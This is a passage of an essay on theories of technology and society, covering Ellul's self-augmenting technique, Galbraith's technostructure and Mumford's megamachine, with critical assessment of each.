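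Dreyfus and Charles Spinosa come closer to a testable claim in *Further Reflections on Heidegger, Technology, and the Everyday*, where they argue that the real danger is one style of practices driving out all the others. An anthropologist could look for this loss by recording whether people still keep teacups, festivals or gardens for reasons unconnected with efficiency. The test would work only if followers of Heidegger accepted a surviving festival as evidence against him, rather than dismissing it, like the view of the Rhine, as something provided for tourists.

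Unlike the instrumental view, the theory explains why people can feel uneasy about a system that works well, and why proposals to protect a forest so often end up listing the services the forest provides. It cannot explain why engineers dammed one river and spared another, or who gained from the decision. It also doesn't help people living beside the next river decide whether to oppose a dam.

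## Ellul on self-augmenting technique, 1954–1988

Unlike Heidegger, who gave no cause for enframing, Jacques Ellul gave five causes for what he called technique. Ellul, a historian and sociologist at the University of Bordeaux who had been a leader in the French Resistance, published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared in 1964, after the novelist Aldous Huxley had recommended the book to an American research centre. Ellul argued that people in modern societies adopt the most efficient method in every field they can, that each step makes further ones necessary, and that nobody can now steer the process.

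### What Ellul meant by technique

A technique, in the broadest sense, is any operation people carry out by a set method for a particular end, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Some techniques use machines, but a filing system, an interview script and a training plan for sprinters are techniques too, and none of them requires a machine. Ellul used "technique", without the article, to mean the "totality of methods rationally arrived at" in every field of human activity, each as efficient as the current state of knowledge allows.

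Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, equates technique with what the German sociologist Max Weber called rationalization. Weber thought people act out of habit, values or emotion, or to reach a goal, and that calculating how to reach goals was displacing the other three motives. In Elwell's example, American students mostly go to college to get better jobs, though many also value learning or want to please their parents. Elwell divides technique into physical technology, organization and a goal-directed habit of mind.

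People have always had techniques, but Ellul argued that before the eighteenth century they used them in only a few areas of life and left the rest to custom and impulse. They had few ways of doing any one job and rarely tried to improve them, and a method that worked in one valley might never reach the next. For example, a village might stop its harvest for a saint's day despite the risk of rain the next day, because it fitted its work to its calendar and had no efficiency expert to object. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) describes techniques as important in earlier societies but never the most important thing.

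The contrast is probably too sharp, since paper and gunpowder both travelled from China to Europe. Ellul could reply that paper took about a thousand years to get there.

Ellul argued that modern technique arose around 1800 because five conditions happened to coincide. Europeans had built up centuries of technical experience. The population was growing, which created more needs and supplied more workers. The economy suited investment in new methods. Society had become "plastic" because the groups that might have resisted change had lost their influence over people. Revolutionary France abolished the guilds in 1791, for example, and enclosure drove English villagers off the common land. Finally, people had formed a clear technical intention, as manufacturers and governments set out to apply better methods wherever they could.

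A historian could test this account by checking whether countries that met only four of the conditions industrialized anyway. Ellul did not take the question much further. The Canadian philosopher George Grant considered this one of the book's main weaknesses, and objected in particular that it did not explain what modern technique owed to Western Christianity. The technical intention also poses a problem for Ellul's argument, because manufacturers and governments formed it for their own reasons, such as profit and military power. Human purposes therefore started the process that he says they no longer direct.

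### How technique grows

Ellul described six main characteristics of modern technique, beginning with automatism. Once people have measured the available methods, they adopt the most efficient one, and he thought they had no more choice in this than in whether four is greater than three. If a parcel company's software finds a route that saves each van nine minutes, the dispatcher adopts it, and a driver who prefers another road can't give a reason that the company will accept. Ellul described a person in this position as "a device for recording effects and results".

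The comparison with arithmetic works only after someone has decided what to count, as the traffic department did when it graded junctions by waiting time. If the parcel company had asked for the route with the fewest accidents, the software might have found a different one. Ellul is right, though, that few dispatchers reconsider the criterion every day.

Because efficient methods succeed, people apply them more widely, and this leads to self-augmentation, the characteristic on which most of the theory rests. Ellul meant that technique now grows without anyone deciding that it should. Much of the growth comes from small improvements by anonymous people. A nurse rearranges a trolley to reach the dressings sooner, a mechanic finds a quicker way to fit a gasket, and their colleagues copy them. Neither means to advance technique in general, and if they had not found these improvements, someone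 else probably would have before long. Ellul concluded that the preceding technical situation "alone is determinative" of what comes next, and that human intervention is only an incidental cause.

Technique also grows because each new method creates problems, and people look to further techniques to solve them. Petrol is a good example, though not one Ellul used. In the 1910s engineers wanted more powerful engines, but higher compression made the fuel ignite at the wrong moment and knock. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. The lead left deposits that damaged the engine, so chemists added a bromine compound that carried it out through the exhaust into the air. In the 1970s, when American law required cleaner exhaust, car makers fitted catalytic converters, but lead ruins the catalyst, so refiners had to sell unleaded petrol. To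 stop the new petrol from knocking, many refiners added a chemical called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and made well water undrinkable in parts of California. Refiners there replaced it with ethanol.

This history supports Ellul, because people met each technical problem with another technique. It also includes a commercial choice, a factor he tended to leave out. Researchers at General Motors already knew in the 1920s that ethanol prevented knocking, but the company could patent the use of lead and could not patent ethanol. Chemistry at the time limited the company to a few workable additives, and it seems to have chosen among them based on expected profit.

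Ellul summed up self-augmentation in two laws. One, the law of irreversibility, holds that people do not undo technical progress within a given civilization. They may drop a method, but they replace it with another. Drivers, for example, replaced leaded petrol with unleaded rather than giving up cars. The law does not cover losses after a civilization collapses, as when builders in western Europe largely stopped making concrete after the Roman Empire fell.

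Under Ellul's law of geometric progression, technique multiplies by some factor at each step, instead of growing arithmetically by a fixed amount, because an advance in one field sets off advances in several others. If each new technique leads on average to *m* others, the first step from a single technique adds *m* techniques, the second adds *m*², and the *n*th adds *m*ⁿ. If *m* is 2, the tenth step adds 1,024 techniques. If *m* is 1, every step adds one technique and the growth is arithmetic. If *m* is below 1, growth eventually stops.

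The petrol chain has an *m* of about 1, since each additive led to one replacement. Growth is geometric only if the steps branch, and some of them did. Car makers who fitted catalytic converters also needed oxygen sensors, engine computers and platinum. But for geometric growth to continue, *m* has to stay above 1 even after people have made the easy improvements, and the steps can't take longer and longer. It also requires engineers and money, which can't keep doubling forever. Chip makers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by employing far more researchers than they did in the 1970s.

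Ellul conceded that particular fields sometimes stall, but held that technique as a whole still accelerates. Testing this would require knowing what counts as one technique. Ellul doesn't define that, so nobody can tell whether the growth is geometric.

### One connected whole

Ellul used "monism" to mean that all modern techniques form a single whole, so people can't keep the good parts and discard the bad. He rejected the common advice to put technology to good use because, in his view, a technique already is a use. A man who deliberately runs over his neighbour, for example, is no longer practising the technique of driving. Ellul's main example of monism was atomic energy, where he claimed that physicists had to develop the bomb before they could develop power stations.

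The history of the reactor counts against Ellul. Enrico Fermi's group ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before anyone tested a bomb. Fermi was working for the bomb programme, so a defender could say that reactors and bombs were inseparable, but Canada has run nuclear power stations for decades without building a bomb.

Ellul's claim about how techniques become linked is more modest and more convincing. Factory owners with more productive machines needed new commercial methods to sell what they made. Workers and customers moved to the cities, where officials had to learn town planning. Entertainers found a mass market there among people who needed relief from urban life. Governments and employers then needed ways to balance production and consumption, and schools to train the workforce.

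Ellul also held that technique had become universal, both across the world and within each society. A ship that loads in Hamburg has to fit the berths in Buenos Aires, so harbour authorities that want the trade build to the same standards, whatever their local customs. Within a society, he thought even artists could not escape technique. A film-maker who cares nothing for efficiency still needs a budget, an insurer and a distributor.

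Ellul inferred autonomy from the other five characteristics of technique. He claimed that economic and political changes no longer drive technical progress but follow from it. For example, he thought the underlying cause of workers' move to the cities was the technical problem of distributing and consuming what the factories produced, not the factory owners' desire to get rich. He also claimed that technique is morally autonomous, meaning that people judge technical operations by technical criteria alone and treat whatever is efficient as right. Heystee notes that Ellul made little effort to prove autonomy separately because he thought the other characteristics already established it. So if monism fails for reactors and bombs, the case for autonomy is weaker too. The moral claim is also too sweeping, since most countries forbid people to sell a kidney even though a market might well shorten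 the waiting lists.

### The missing feedback

In *The Technological System* (French 1977, English 1980), Ellul treated the techniques of a modern society as one system. He wrote there that technology "ultimately depends only on itself" and resembles an organism tending towards closure (quoted in the last chapter of Elwell's *Technique and Control*). His most useful addition to the theory comes under the heading "The Absence of Feedback".

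Feedback means that the results of a process alter the process, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room is too warm. Ellul claimed that the technological system has no such feedback. When a technique does harm, people add a second technique to deal with the harm and leave the first one running. Similarly, a household without a thermostat might leave the boiler on and buy an air conditioner. The room would be comfortable, but the family would be paying to run both machines without having asked why the boiler was on.

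People who suffer the harm could provide corrective feedback by protesting, but Ellul had an explanation for why they seldom do. He argued that schools, advertisers and employers fit people to the system, and that entertainment makes up for dull work and nervous strain. He called such compensations "thoroughly indispensable". *The Technological Society* had already described a man who finds his work incomprehensible and escapes to the cinema, where he can be a hero for an hour or two, feels better, and goes back to the same job the next day.

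The claim that there is no feedback is too strong. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that Midgley had also helped to develop, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and manufacturers eventually stopped making nearly all of them, which corrected the problem at its source. Leaded petrol for cars has gone too, but Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped only in 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery, and doctors had warned about the lead in the 1920s. Ellul seems right that nothing corrects the course automatically. Somebody has to measure the harm and somebody with enough power has to act on the measurement, and either step can take decades.

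In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), Ellul attributed such delays partly to firms and governments, which promote the benefits of new techniques and leave out the costs, so people who might have objected learn of the harm late. Elwell thinks both later books mostly repeat earlier ideas. That seems unfair to the feedback argument, which turns a general complaint about growth into a claim that researchers can check one harm at a time.

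### Could anything refute the theory?

Elwell calls technological determinism "a standard charge" against Ellul. The charge is hard to settle, partly because Ellul defined some of his terms in ways that protect his claims from evidence. On Heystee's reading, work stops being technical to the extent that someone makes a meaningful choice in doing it. If a town keeps a slow ferry because the residents are fond of it, Ellul can say that the council did not make a technical decision. Technical decisions are then automatic by definition, and no counterexample is possible.

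Ellul thought that real choices were becoming rarer. Researchers could still test this by asking what share of decisions people now make on grounds of efficiency, and whether that share is rising. For example, they could read a century of council minutes and count how often councillors gave a reason other than cost or speed.

He protected his claims about workers in much the same way. Workers in repetitive jobs often say they are satisfied. Ellul took this as a sign that they had gone numb, though he allowed that some might not have. Marcuse had interpreted workers' contentment similarly.

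Some old forecasts provide a rough test of whether the technical situation alone determines what comes next. In 1960 the French weekly *L'Express* printed scientists' predictions for the year 2000, which Ellul took seriously because some came from Nobel laureates and members of the Moscow Academy of Sciences. The scientists expected that all food would be synthetic, trips to the moon would be commonplace, natural reproduction would be illegal, and electronic banks would send knowledge straight to the human nervous system. Almost none of this happened. Ellul did not make these predictions, and he believed that technique has no goal, so he need not have expected anyone to foresee where it was heading. But if the technical situation alone determined what came next, the people who knew it best should have made better predictions.

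### Ways out

In the chapter that discusses these forecasts, Ellul wrote that it is "vanity to pretend" the coming technical world "can be checked or guided". He dismissed Communists who expected history to turn technique into freedom, and philosophers such as Henri Bergson, who hoped that people would regain control through "an additional quantity of soul". Some engineers wanted to build machines to help people cope with their technical surroundings, but Ellul replied that these were only more techniques. Others wanted to calculate society's proper goals from human needs, and he objected that they would have to leave out everything they could not measure.

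Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He said that he was describing how whole societies tend to develop, which left individuals room to act freely, and that the tendencies would become inevitable only if people gave up their responsibilities. In the foreword to the American edition he named three things that could prove his forecast wrong. A general war might destroy technological society along with most of its members. Enough people might recognize the threat to their freedom and resolve to upset the course of events. Or God might intervene. (Ellul was a Protestant lay theologian, and he meant it.)

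Of the three, only an awakening gives people something to work for, but Ellul says little about how they would change a system that supplies their food and wages. He did campaign in the 1970s against tourist development on the Aquitaine coast. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, read Ellul and concluded that people should destroy the industrial system.

The foreword and the chapter can't both be right as they stand. If enough people could change the course of technique, it isn't vanity to try. A more careful version is that people can sometimes redirect technique by acting together in large numbers, but not by acting separately. That fits most of Ellul's evidence and the Montreal agreement, but it makes technique's autonomy a matter of degree.

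### Who acts when technique acts?

Ellul often writes that technique requires one thing or refuses another, as if it were a person. Heystee argues that Ellul did not mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do, and restates the theory in terms of people performing technical operations. Most take part willingly. Accountants, doctors and factory workers learn to do their jobs as efficiently as possible and believe that efficiency helps them get what they want. The few who choose an inefficient life end up at the margins, where they don't get in anyone's way. This is why Heystee calls technique out of control but not "rogue", and thinks the description held before anyone had built a dangerous AI.

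Heystee admits that the restatement is hard to sustain for autonomy. One example is Ellul's sentence "Technique tolerates no judgment from without." In terms of people, it might mean that an engineer who objects to an efficient design on moral grounds usually loses the argument, or her job. That is often true, but it matters who overrules her. It may be an owner afraid of competitors, a general afraid of an enemy or a minister with an election to win, and their reasons come from outside engineering.

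In *Technique and Control*, Elwell likewise finds that Ellul plays down how far firms and governments drive innovation. The Allies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War led to one of the first electronic computers, and the American Department of Defense later developed the network that became the internet. Elwell also draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's study of early print shops. The printers had debts and overheads, so they kept looking for new customers, printing official documents for governments, propaganda for the Church and seditious tracts for radicals.

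Elwell thinks Ellul's theory has held up well. But in Elwell's version, technique belongs mainly to large organizations, which refine their methods in pursuit of profits, votes or defence and use advertising and propaganda to win public support.

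## Galbraith on the technostructure and corporate planning, 1967–1974

If technique belongs mainly to large organizations, as Elwell argues, it matters why they grew so large and who runs them. The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith had observed them closely while controlling prices for the American government during the Second World War. He first broadcast his theory in the BBC's *Reith Lectures 1966*. Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, argued that advanced technology requires large firms to plan years ahead, and that they can plan only if they control the markets in which they buy and sell. He thought power over these firms had passed from their owners to a body of specialists, which he called the technostructure.

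### Two Fords

Galbraith defined technology as the systematic application of organized knowledge to practical tasks. People have to divide a task to apply such knowledge to it. A metallurgist can do little for a car as a whole but can improve the engine block, and a chemist can improve the paint. Others then have to fit this work together.

Henry Ford and his partners founded the Ford Motor Company in June 1903 and had a car on the market by October. Investors had put in $28,000 in cash, and the company employed an average of 125 men that year. Workers could fetch ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. The Dodge brothers, whose machine shop also worked on other products, supplied the engine and chassis, and Galbraith thought they could have switched from petrol engines to steam within hours. The first cars had brakes that didn't work, and a Los Angeles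 dealer complained that the front wheels turned the wrong way. Ford soon fixed these faults, and they did the company no lasting harm.

Ford spent three and a half years preparing the Mustang, which it introduced in the spring of 1964. For the last eighteen months, the company was fairly firmly committed to one design. It spent $9 million on engineering and styling and $50 million on tooling, and changing the car appreciably would have meant redoing much of this work. By then Ford had 317,000 employees and about $6 billion in assets.

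Galbraith's comparison of Ford's 1903 car with the 1964 Mustang exaggerates the effect of technology. Suppliers owned much of the equipment used to make the 1903 car, as he acknowledged, and most of Ford's employees in 1964 were not working on the Mustang. A fairer comparison would use workers and equipment per car. But the Mustang's longer lead time and specialized tools are real differences, and most of his argument depends on them.

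A company that spends $59 million on a car before selling one needs to know in advance what buyers will pay and what its steel and labour will cost. For Galbraith, planning therefore meant both making a forecast and acting to make it come true. A firm could buy its supplier, as oil companies bought oil wells, or sign long contracts with other large firms. It could also use its size. General Motors made about half of all American cars, so no single customer could affect its prices, and its rivals did not want to start a price war that General Motors would probably win.

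Large firms also secured their own capital by retaining part of their profits. In 1976 American businesses saved $198 billion, compared with only $78 billion for individuals. A firm with its own savings did not need a banker, who might want a say in how it spent the money. For the riskiest projects, such as new weapons, the government guaranteed a buyer. It also used taxes and public spending to steady total demand, so that a new model was less likely to reach the showrooms during a depression. In 1952 Galbraith had described big business, big unions and big government as balancing one another, but he dropped that idea in 1967, as the *TLS* article *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* points out.

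Galbraith used the term "planning system" for roughly the thousand largest corporations, which accounted for more than half of industrial production. Farmers, repairers and millions of other small businesses still depended on the market. He concluded that "the enemy of the market is not ideology but the engineer", because he thought Soviet planners were responding to the same technical needs as the large corporations.

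Galbraith's argument sounds much like Marx on the steam-mill. The economist Harry Johnson's review *Marxism for moderns* (1967) made the connection, crediting Galbraith with understanding Marx's method and applying it scientifically. But Galbraith was more cautious than his slogans suggest. He began with technology because it was a logical place to start, and he said that specialization and large organizations were causes of technical change as well as results. His claim that the Soviet and American economic systems were converging now looks wrong. The Soviet economy collapsed and the American one did not, so the differences between them mattered more than he allowed.

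### Who decides about a toaster?

Galbraith argued that power goes to whoever controls the factor of production that is hardest to obtain or replace. For centuries this was land. During the nineteenth century it became capital, because someone with money could easily buy land and hire workers. By the 1960s large firms had plenty of capital but could not easily assemble a working organization of specialists. The technostructure consists of everyone who contributes specialized knowledge to a firm's group decisions, from senior executives down to, but not including, the office and factory workers who mostly follow instructions.

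Galbraith illustrated this with an imaginary toaster that prints a message on the toast. Someone in product development has the idea. Engineers work out whether the printing is feasible and what it would cost, and market researchers estimate how many people would buy the toaster. If these specialists advise against it, the president of General Electric lacks the knowledge to overrule them. If they recommend it, he is unlikely to risk missing the opportunity. He formally approves the toaster, but other people have already made the decision.

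Galbraith had been in that president's position. When he ran price control, decisions came to him after lawyers, economists and accountants had worked on them. Reopening one would have taken hours or days, during which his staff would have made a dozen more. He concluded that when a group exercises power, the power passes into the organization "irrevocably", because only another group with similar knowledge can safely review its decisions.

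Shareholders had even less influence. In 1956 more than 100,000 Bethlehem Steel shareholders let a committee of managers vote on their behalf. The committee voted for directors whom management had chosen entirely from its own ranks. A dissatisfied shareholder could sell, but selling did not change how the company was run.

As further evidence, Galbraith described bosses who tried to keep control. Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, dismissed some fifty senior officers, and the company fell far behind its rival Sears, Roebuck. His case shows that a boss can do great damage by driving out his specialists, but not that he has to accept whatever they propose. Galbraith conceded that leaders choose who sits on the committees. This power is considerable, because a president who wants smaller cars can promote the engineers who want them too.

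### Growth before profit

The specialists who run a firm need not want what its owners want. According to Galbraith, they first want the firm to earn enough for it to survive and for them to keep their autonomy. If it loses money, it has to turn to bankers, who will ask questions, and shareholders may revolt. But very high profits go mostly to other people. A technostructure will therefore avoid a gamble that might double profits but might also produce a loss.

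Galbraith argued that once a firm's earnings are secure, the technostructure's main goal is growth in sales, because a growing firm creates more senior posts and chances of promotion. Technical achievement and rising dividends come next. The British economist Robin Marris had reached similar conclusions about growth in 1964. One objection was that growth and profit are hard to tell apart as goals, because a firm needs profits to grow. Galbraith replied that over any given period a firm seeking the most growth will set different prices from one seeking the most profit.

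He cited a study by Monsen, Chiu and Cooley, who compared large firms controlled by managers with those whose owners still had a substantial interest. From 1952 to 1963 the manager-controlled firms consistently earned lower returns on invested capital. Galbraith would predict this, but there are other explanations. The managers may have been less careful with other people's money, or families may have kept their shares in the more profitable firms. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to know whether the firms with lower returns grew faster.

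The left-wing political theorist Ralph Miliband saw the book as another version of the familiar thesis that capitalism had changed too much to need abolishing. Marcuse had already rejected the idea of a separate managerial class in 1941. In their view, it makes little difference whether managers or shareholders run General Motors if both need it to make money.

### Who makes people want things?

In economics textbooks, consumers decide what they want and firms respond. Galbraith called this the accepted sequence and contrasted it with a revised sequence, in which firms shape the wants they serve. A firm works out what it can make and would like to sell, then uses advertising, design and its sales force to get people to buy it. He thought this was possible only because most Americans had become comfortable. Nobody can persuade a hungry man to spend his last dollar on anything but food, but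 persuasion may affect whether a well-fed man buys an electric razor or an electric toothbrush.

Galbraith's theory resembles Marcuse's account of false needs, but it depends on who shapes a want rather than on whether the want is genuine. Winner later extended the idea beyond business as reverse adaptation. Galbraith thought that a government ban on a dangerous car design mainly limited the car makers' power to manage their customers, though the car makers could say it interfered with the customer's choice.

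Friedrich Hayek had objected to an earlier form of the argument in Galbraith's *The Affluent Society*. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Hayek thought that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex, including their love of music, and that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. He was right that a learned want can be worth having, but Galbraith's revised sequence is compatible with this, because it depends on whether firms can create demand for a product reliably enough to plan on the sales.

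Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with Galbraith in a review of his book in autumn 1967. Solow argued that rival advertisements, such as those of the car-rental firms Hertz and Avis, cancel each other out and leave the consumer's basic choices intact. He also thought that firms still largely maximized profits, and that the technostructure was an insubstantial idea. He predicted that economists would ignore the book because they were "determined little thinkers" who worked on smaller questions, which he considered sensible. Galbraith recounted the dispute in a later edition.

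Galbraith answered that specialization should not protect large errors about how firms and markets work. In the later edition, he added that if advertising cancels out, then cigarette advertising must have no effect on smoking. They may both have been partly right, because advertisements can cancel out between brands and still increase total sales. But Galbraith's theory needs each firm to control demand for its own products. Ford had to sell Mustangs, and if General Motors could spend as much to win the same customers, neither company had that control. The dispute continued into the following year, when Marris joined in and Solow (1968) responded to him in *The truth further refined*.

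Critics also cited the Edsel, a car that Ford planned with great care in the 1950s and that few people bought. Galbraith replied that the Edsel was famous because such failures were exceptional. This could be true, but testing it would require counting all the new products that large firms launched, including the forgotten failures.

### The owners come back

Galbraith had good evidence that the largest firms were secure. In all but two of the years from 1954 to 1976, at least ninety-six of the hundred biggest industrial companies avoided a loss. He knew that a poorly performing company might attract a takeover bid, but thought General Motors, Exxon and IBM were too big for this to be a serious danger.

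In the 1980s, corporate raiders found ways to buy very large companies with money borrowed against the companies themselves. In 1989 the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts bought RJR Nabisco, a cigarette and biscuit maker, for about $25 billion. Managers of companies bought this way had to use company earnings to repay lenders, so they lost the independent source of money their autonomy had depended on. Managers elsewhere sold divisions and cut staff to raise the share price before a raider arrived. Boards also began to pay executives largely in shares and share options, which gave them the same interest as the owners. By the 1990s many executives described their job as increasing shareholder value.

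Even the companies that had seemed safest changed. General Motors lost more than $4 billion in 1991, and IBM lost nearly $5 billion in 1992. Outside directors then helped force out both chief executives. IBM's new head was Louis Gerstner, who had been running RJR Nabisco for Kohlberg Kravis Roberts.

Galbraith had partly allowed for this. He wrote that capital would regain power if earnings failed, and added in a note that high interest rates could interrupt or even reverse the shift of power. In 1985 he admitted that he had not foreseen the takeovers or the competition from Japan, and that he had underestimated how mediocre an ageing technostructure could become. But he saw the takeovers as a way for managers to expand their firms and gain power. That interpretation fits a company that buys others to grow, but not a raider who buys a company to break it up.

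His son, the economist James Galbraith, defended the theory in a 2007 foreword. He blamed the industrial collapse of the early 1980s on the US Federal Reserve, which had raised interest rates to about 20 per cent. He also argued that Japanese car makers had their own planning system, so their success did not show that free markets ruled. Mother Jones' *Mission* (2006) also blames high interest rates, and describes them as part of a campaign against organized labour.

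High interest rates can explain why many firms ran short of money in 1981 and 1982. They explain the takeovers less well, because the largest came later in the decade, when rates had fallen and raiders could borrow billions. If power goes to whatever is scarce, owners should not have gained it while money was so easy to borrow. The Japanese case also doesn't support the claim that American firms controlled their markets, since Detroit's carmakers had planned as carefully as ever and still lost customers to Toyota.

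The computer industry weakened another step in Galbraith's argument. Specialists left large firms to start their own, which Mother Jones attributes partly to microprocessors having uses in many fields, unlike wind tunnels. An early chip maker could sell to several industries, much as the Dodge brothers could work on engines or bicycles. Some founders also became more important than Galbraith had thought possible in a mature company. He had argued that investors would follow news of a man's blood pressure if he really ran a large corporation, and that they did not. In October 2008, a false report that Steve Jobs had suffered a heart attack briefly lowered Apple's share price.

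As Galbraith said, large firms still needed to pool the knowledge of many specialists, and this need continued to give the specialists some power. Gerstner could not have designed a computer processor, and no raider could have run a cigarette factory alone. But owners and lenders did not need specialist knowledge to close a division, replace a chief executive or decide how much profit the firm could keep. Galbraith was wrong to infer that the people with the indispensable knowledge would also go on choosing the firm's goals.

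The arrangement Galbraith described lasted a few decades, and people ended it mainly by changing how firms borrowed money and paid their executives. Technology became more complex over the same period, which on his theory should have strengthened the technostructure. Investors could reverse the arrangement because they had votes and could raise billions of dollars. The customers whose wants the firms had managed, and the workers who lost their jobs in the reorganizations, had little say before or after.

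## Mumford on the megamachine, 1934–1970

Galbraith thought advanced technology had made large organizations necessary. Lewis Mumford, an American historian and architecture critic, came to think that the large organization was the first great machine. He argued that Egyptian kings had assembled such a machine out of people more than four thousand years before the steam engine.

Mumford had started with higher hopes for machinery. In *Technics and Civilization*, Mumford (1934) complained that popular historians dated the machine age from James Watt's steam engine, although western Europeans had been developing machines for at least seven centuries by then. P2P Foundation's *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology* reprints some of his evidence, including that England had about five thousand water-mills by the time of the Domesday survey in 1086, or one for every four hundred people.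 Mumford called this age of wood and water "eotechnic" and the later age of coal and iron "paleotechnic". He hated the smoke and slums of the paleotechnic age, but he believed that a cleaner "neotechnic" age of electricity had begun to replace it. Electric factories did not have to cluster around coalfields, and even a small workshop could have all the power it needed.

By 1959 Mumford was calling *Technics and Civilization* "something of a museum piece", and he said he had been quite wrong to think that people were losing their faith in the machine. Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, points to two events that darkened Mumford's view. His son Geddes died on the Italian front in 1944, and a year later American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

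Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, divided technology by who directs it, rather than by its source of power as he had before. In democratic technics, people produce things on a small scale and the craftsman or farmer stays in charge, even when he uses machines. No official told Athenian potters how to shape a vase, for example. Authoritarian technics puts thousands of people to work in one system under central direction. Mumford thought the two had existed side by side since about the fourth millennium BC. He considered authoritarian technics immensely powerful but unstable, and democratic technics weak but very hard to destroy. An army that burned one Athenian pottery left all the others working.

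Mumford's contrast between authoritarian and democratic technics combines the size of an operation with who controls it, and the two do not always go together. A small farm worked by slaves is not democratic, and the members of a large cooperative may elect its managers. Mumford could answer that large organizations are much easier to run without elections than with them, which is probably true.

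### A machine made of people

In *The First Megamachine* (1966), Mumford named the ancient organization the "megamachine", and he meant "machine" almost literally. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, roughly, as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that transmit motion and do work under human control. Mumford argued that the workforce that built the pyramids met this definition, although its parts were human.

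Mumford's main example was the Great Pyramid at Giza. Its sides are 755 feet long, differing by less than eight inches, and it was originally 481 feet high. Workers hauled the stones on sledges and raised them with ramps and levers, without wheels or pulleys. One slab above the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. Mumford put the workforce at 100,000 men with a combined power of about 10,000 horsepower, or a tenth of a horsepower each, which is about what a fit person can keep up all day.

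The megamachine's parts included divided labour and a chain of command. Quarrymen, masons and haulers each did a single job, and an overseer could replace any of them. The king's orders passed through his architect and officials down to the gangs. A good official passed them on unchanged, and Mumford wrote that a classic bureaucracy "originates nothing". He thought this explained why kings favoured enormous projects. An overseer could see whether a block had moved, but no bureaucracy could run a thousand small workshops whose workers had their own methods and pride.

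Scribes made the chain of command reliable because, as Mumford (1967) argued in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, a written order lets a superior find out later who failed to carry it out. The earliest scribes mostly kept accounts of grain, cattle and pottery. A ceremonial mace of King Narmer, from around 3000 BC, records the capture of 120,000 prisoners, 400,000 oxen and 1,422,000 goats, though the king may have made up the numbers. Mumford considered the counting a greater feat than the capture.

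The last part was belief, because Mumford thought that soldiers could drive men to work but that force alone could not have concentrated so much labour for so long. Priests taught that the king was a god and that everyone else's prosperity depended on his. They also kept their knowledge of the calendar and the omens secret, because people who could check their predictions would have noticed the mistakes. If the king lost a war or his subjects began to doubt him, the work gangs and officials would scatter.

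Mumford thought archaeologists had missed the megamachine because its parts were people. An abandoned steam engine leaves a boiler behind, but when the gangs went home only the pyramid remained. He therefore inferred the machine from what it had made, writing that the Great Pyramid could "emphatically not" have been built without one. The inference depends on the assumption that no other kind of organization could have done the job.

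### Bombs, computers and a new priesthood

In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) argued that governments reassembled the megamachine during the Second World War. In the American atomic bomb project, the President played the king and a secret group of scientists played the priests, with a greatly enlarged bureaucracy, army and industry beneath them. Mumford thought war was the best condition for assembling such a machine, and that a constant threat of war held it together afterwards. He wrote that within a decade of the first bomb, military planners were directing much of the American economy, including universities and firms that had once run their own affairs.

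To show how large the new machine was, Mumford claimed that the atomic energy programme had cost $35 billion in twenty years, more than America's entire military spending in the Second World War. The comparison is wrong, since the war cost America roughly $300 billion. The Cold War military budget he also cited, more than $50 billion a year, is better evidence for his point.

In his 1964 essay, Mumford had said that the new system had no king. Authority lay in the system itself, and even its managers and scientists were "trapped by the very perfection of the organization they have invented". He attributed their behaviour to an irrational compulsion to extend their control. A simpler explanation for the bombs is that American and Soviet generals each had good reason to fear the other side's weapons, so both could keep building their own without any such compulsion. Mumford came close to this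 explanation when he wrote about the threat of war, but he treated the threat mainly as a means of enlarging the machine.

Mumford thought computers could overcome a weakness of the ancient megamachine, its dependence on human parts, who were sometimes disobedient and had purposes of their own. Automation could replace these people, and computers could watch whoever remained. Loeb quotes his forecast that a Central Computer would take the place of the divine king, and that eventually no action or conversation would escape it. Mumford was less impressed by the computers of his day. He called some of the enthusiasm for them overrated and cited the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing. He also praised the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned against using people as machine parts. Mumford said that total control was possible but not determined.

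### The megatechnic bribe

Egyptian overseers could beat people who disobeyed, but Mumford needed another explanation for obedience in countries where people could vote and change jobs. In 1964 he described a "magnificent bribe". The modern system shared goods widely, as democracy required, and gave ordinary people food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that few rich people had once enjoyed. In return, they had to take everything the system provided and ask for nothing else, so a family could choose among dozens of cars, for example, but could not choose a town where nobody needed one.

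In 1970 Mumford developed this into the "megatechnic bribe". He wrote that people regarded any attempt to live apart from the system as a form of sabotage. The arch-enemy of the affluent economy would therefore be Henry Thoreau, who had lived for two years in a cabin by Walden Pond, and not Karl Marx. (The Philosophical Society's *Lewis Mumford* reprints the passage.)

Mumford's idea of the bribe resembles Marcuse's account of comfort, but it doesn't depend on deciding which needs are false. Mumford admitted that the goods were real and that many were admirable. He objected that people had to give up the right to refuse in exchange for them. This makes his claim easier to test, because a researcher can ask what someone loses by doing without a car, a telephone or a bank account, and whether that loss is growing.

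The Amish are a difficult case for the strong version of the claim. They live in the middle of the United States, refuse to own cars and do without mains electricity, and few of their neighbours consider this sabotage. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But the Amish refuse as a community, with their own workshops and mutual aid. Someone living this way alone in a suburb of Cleveland would find it much harder to get to work.

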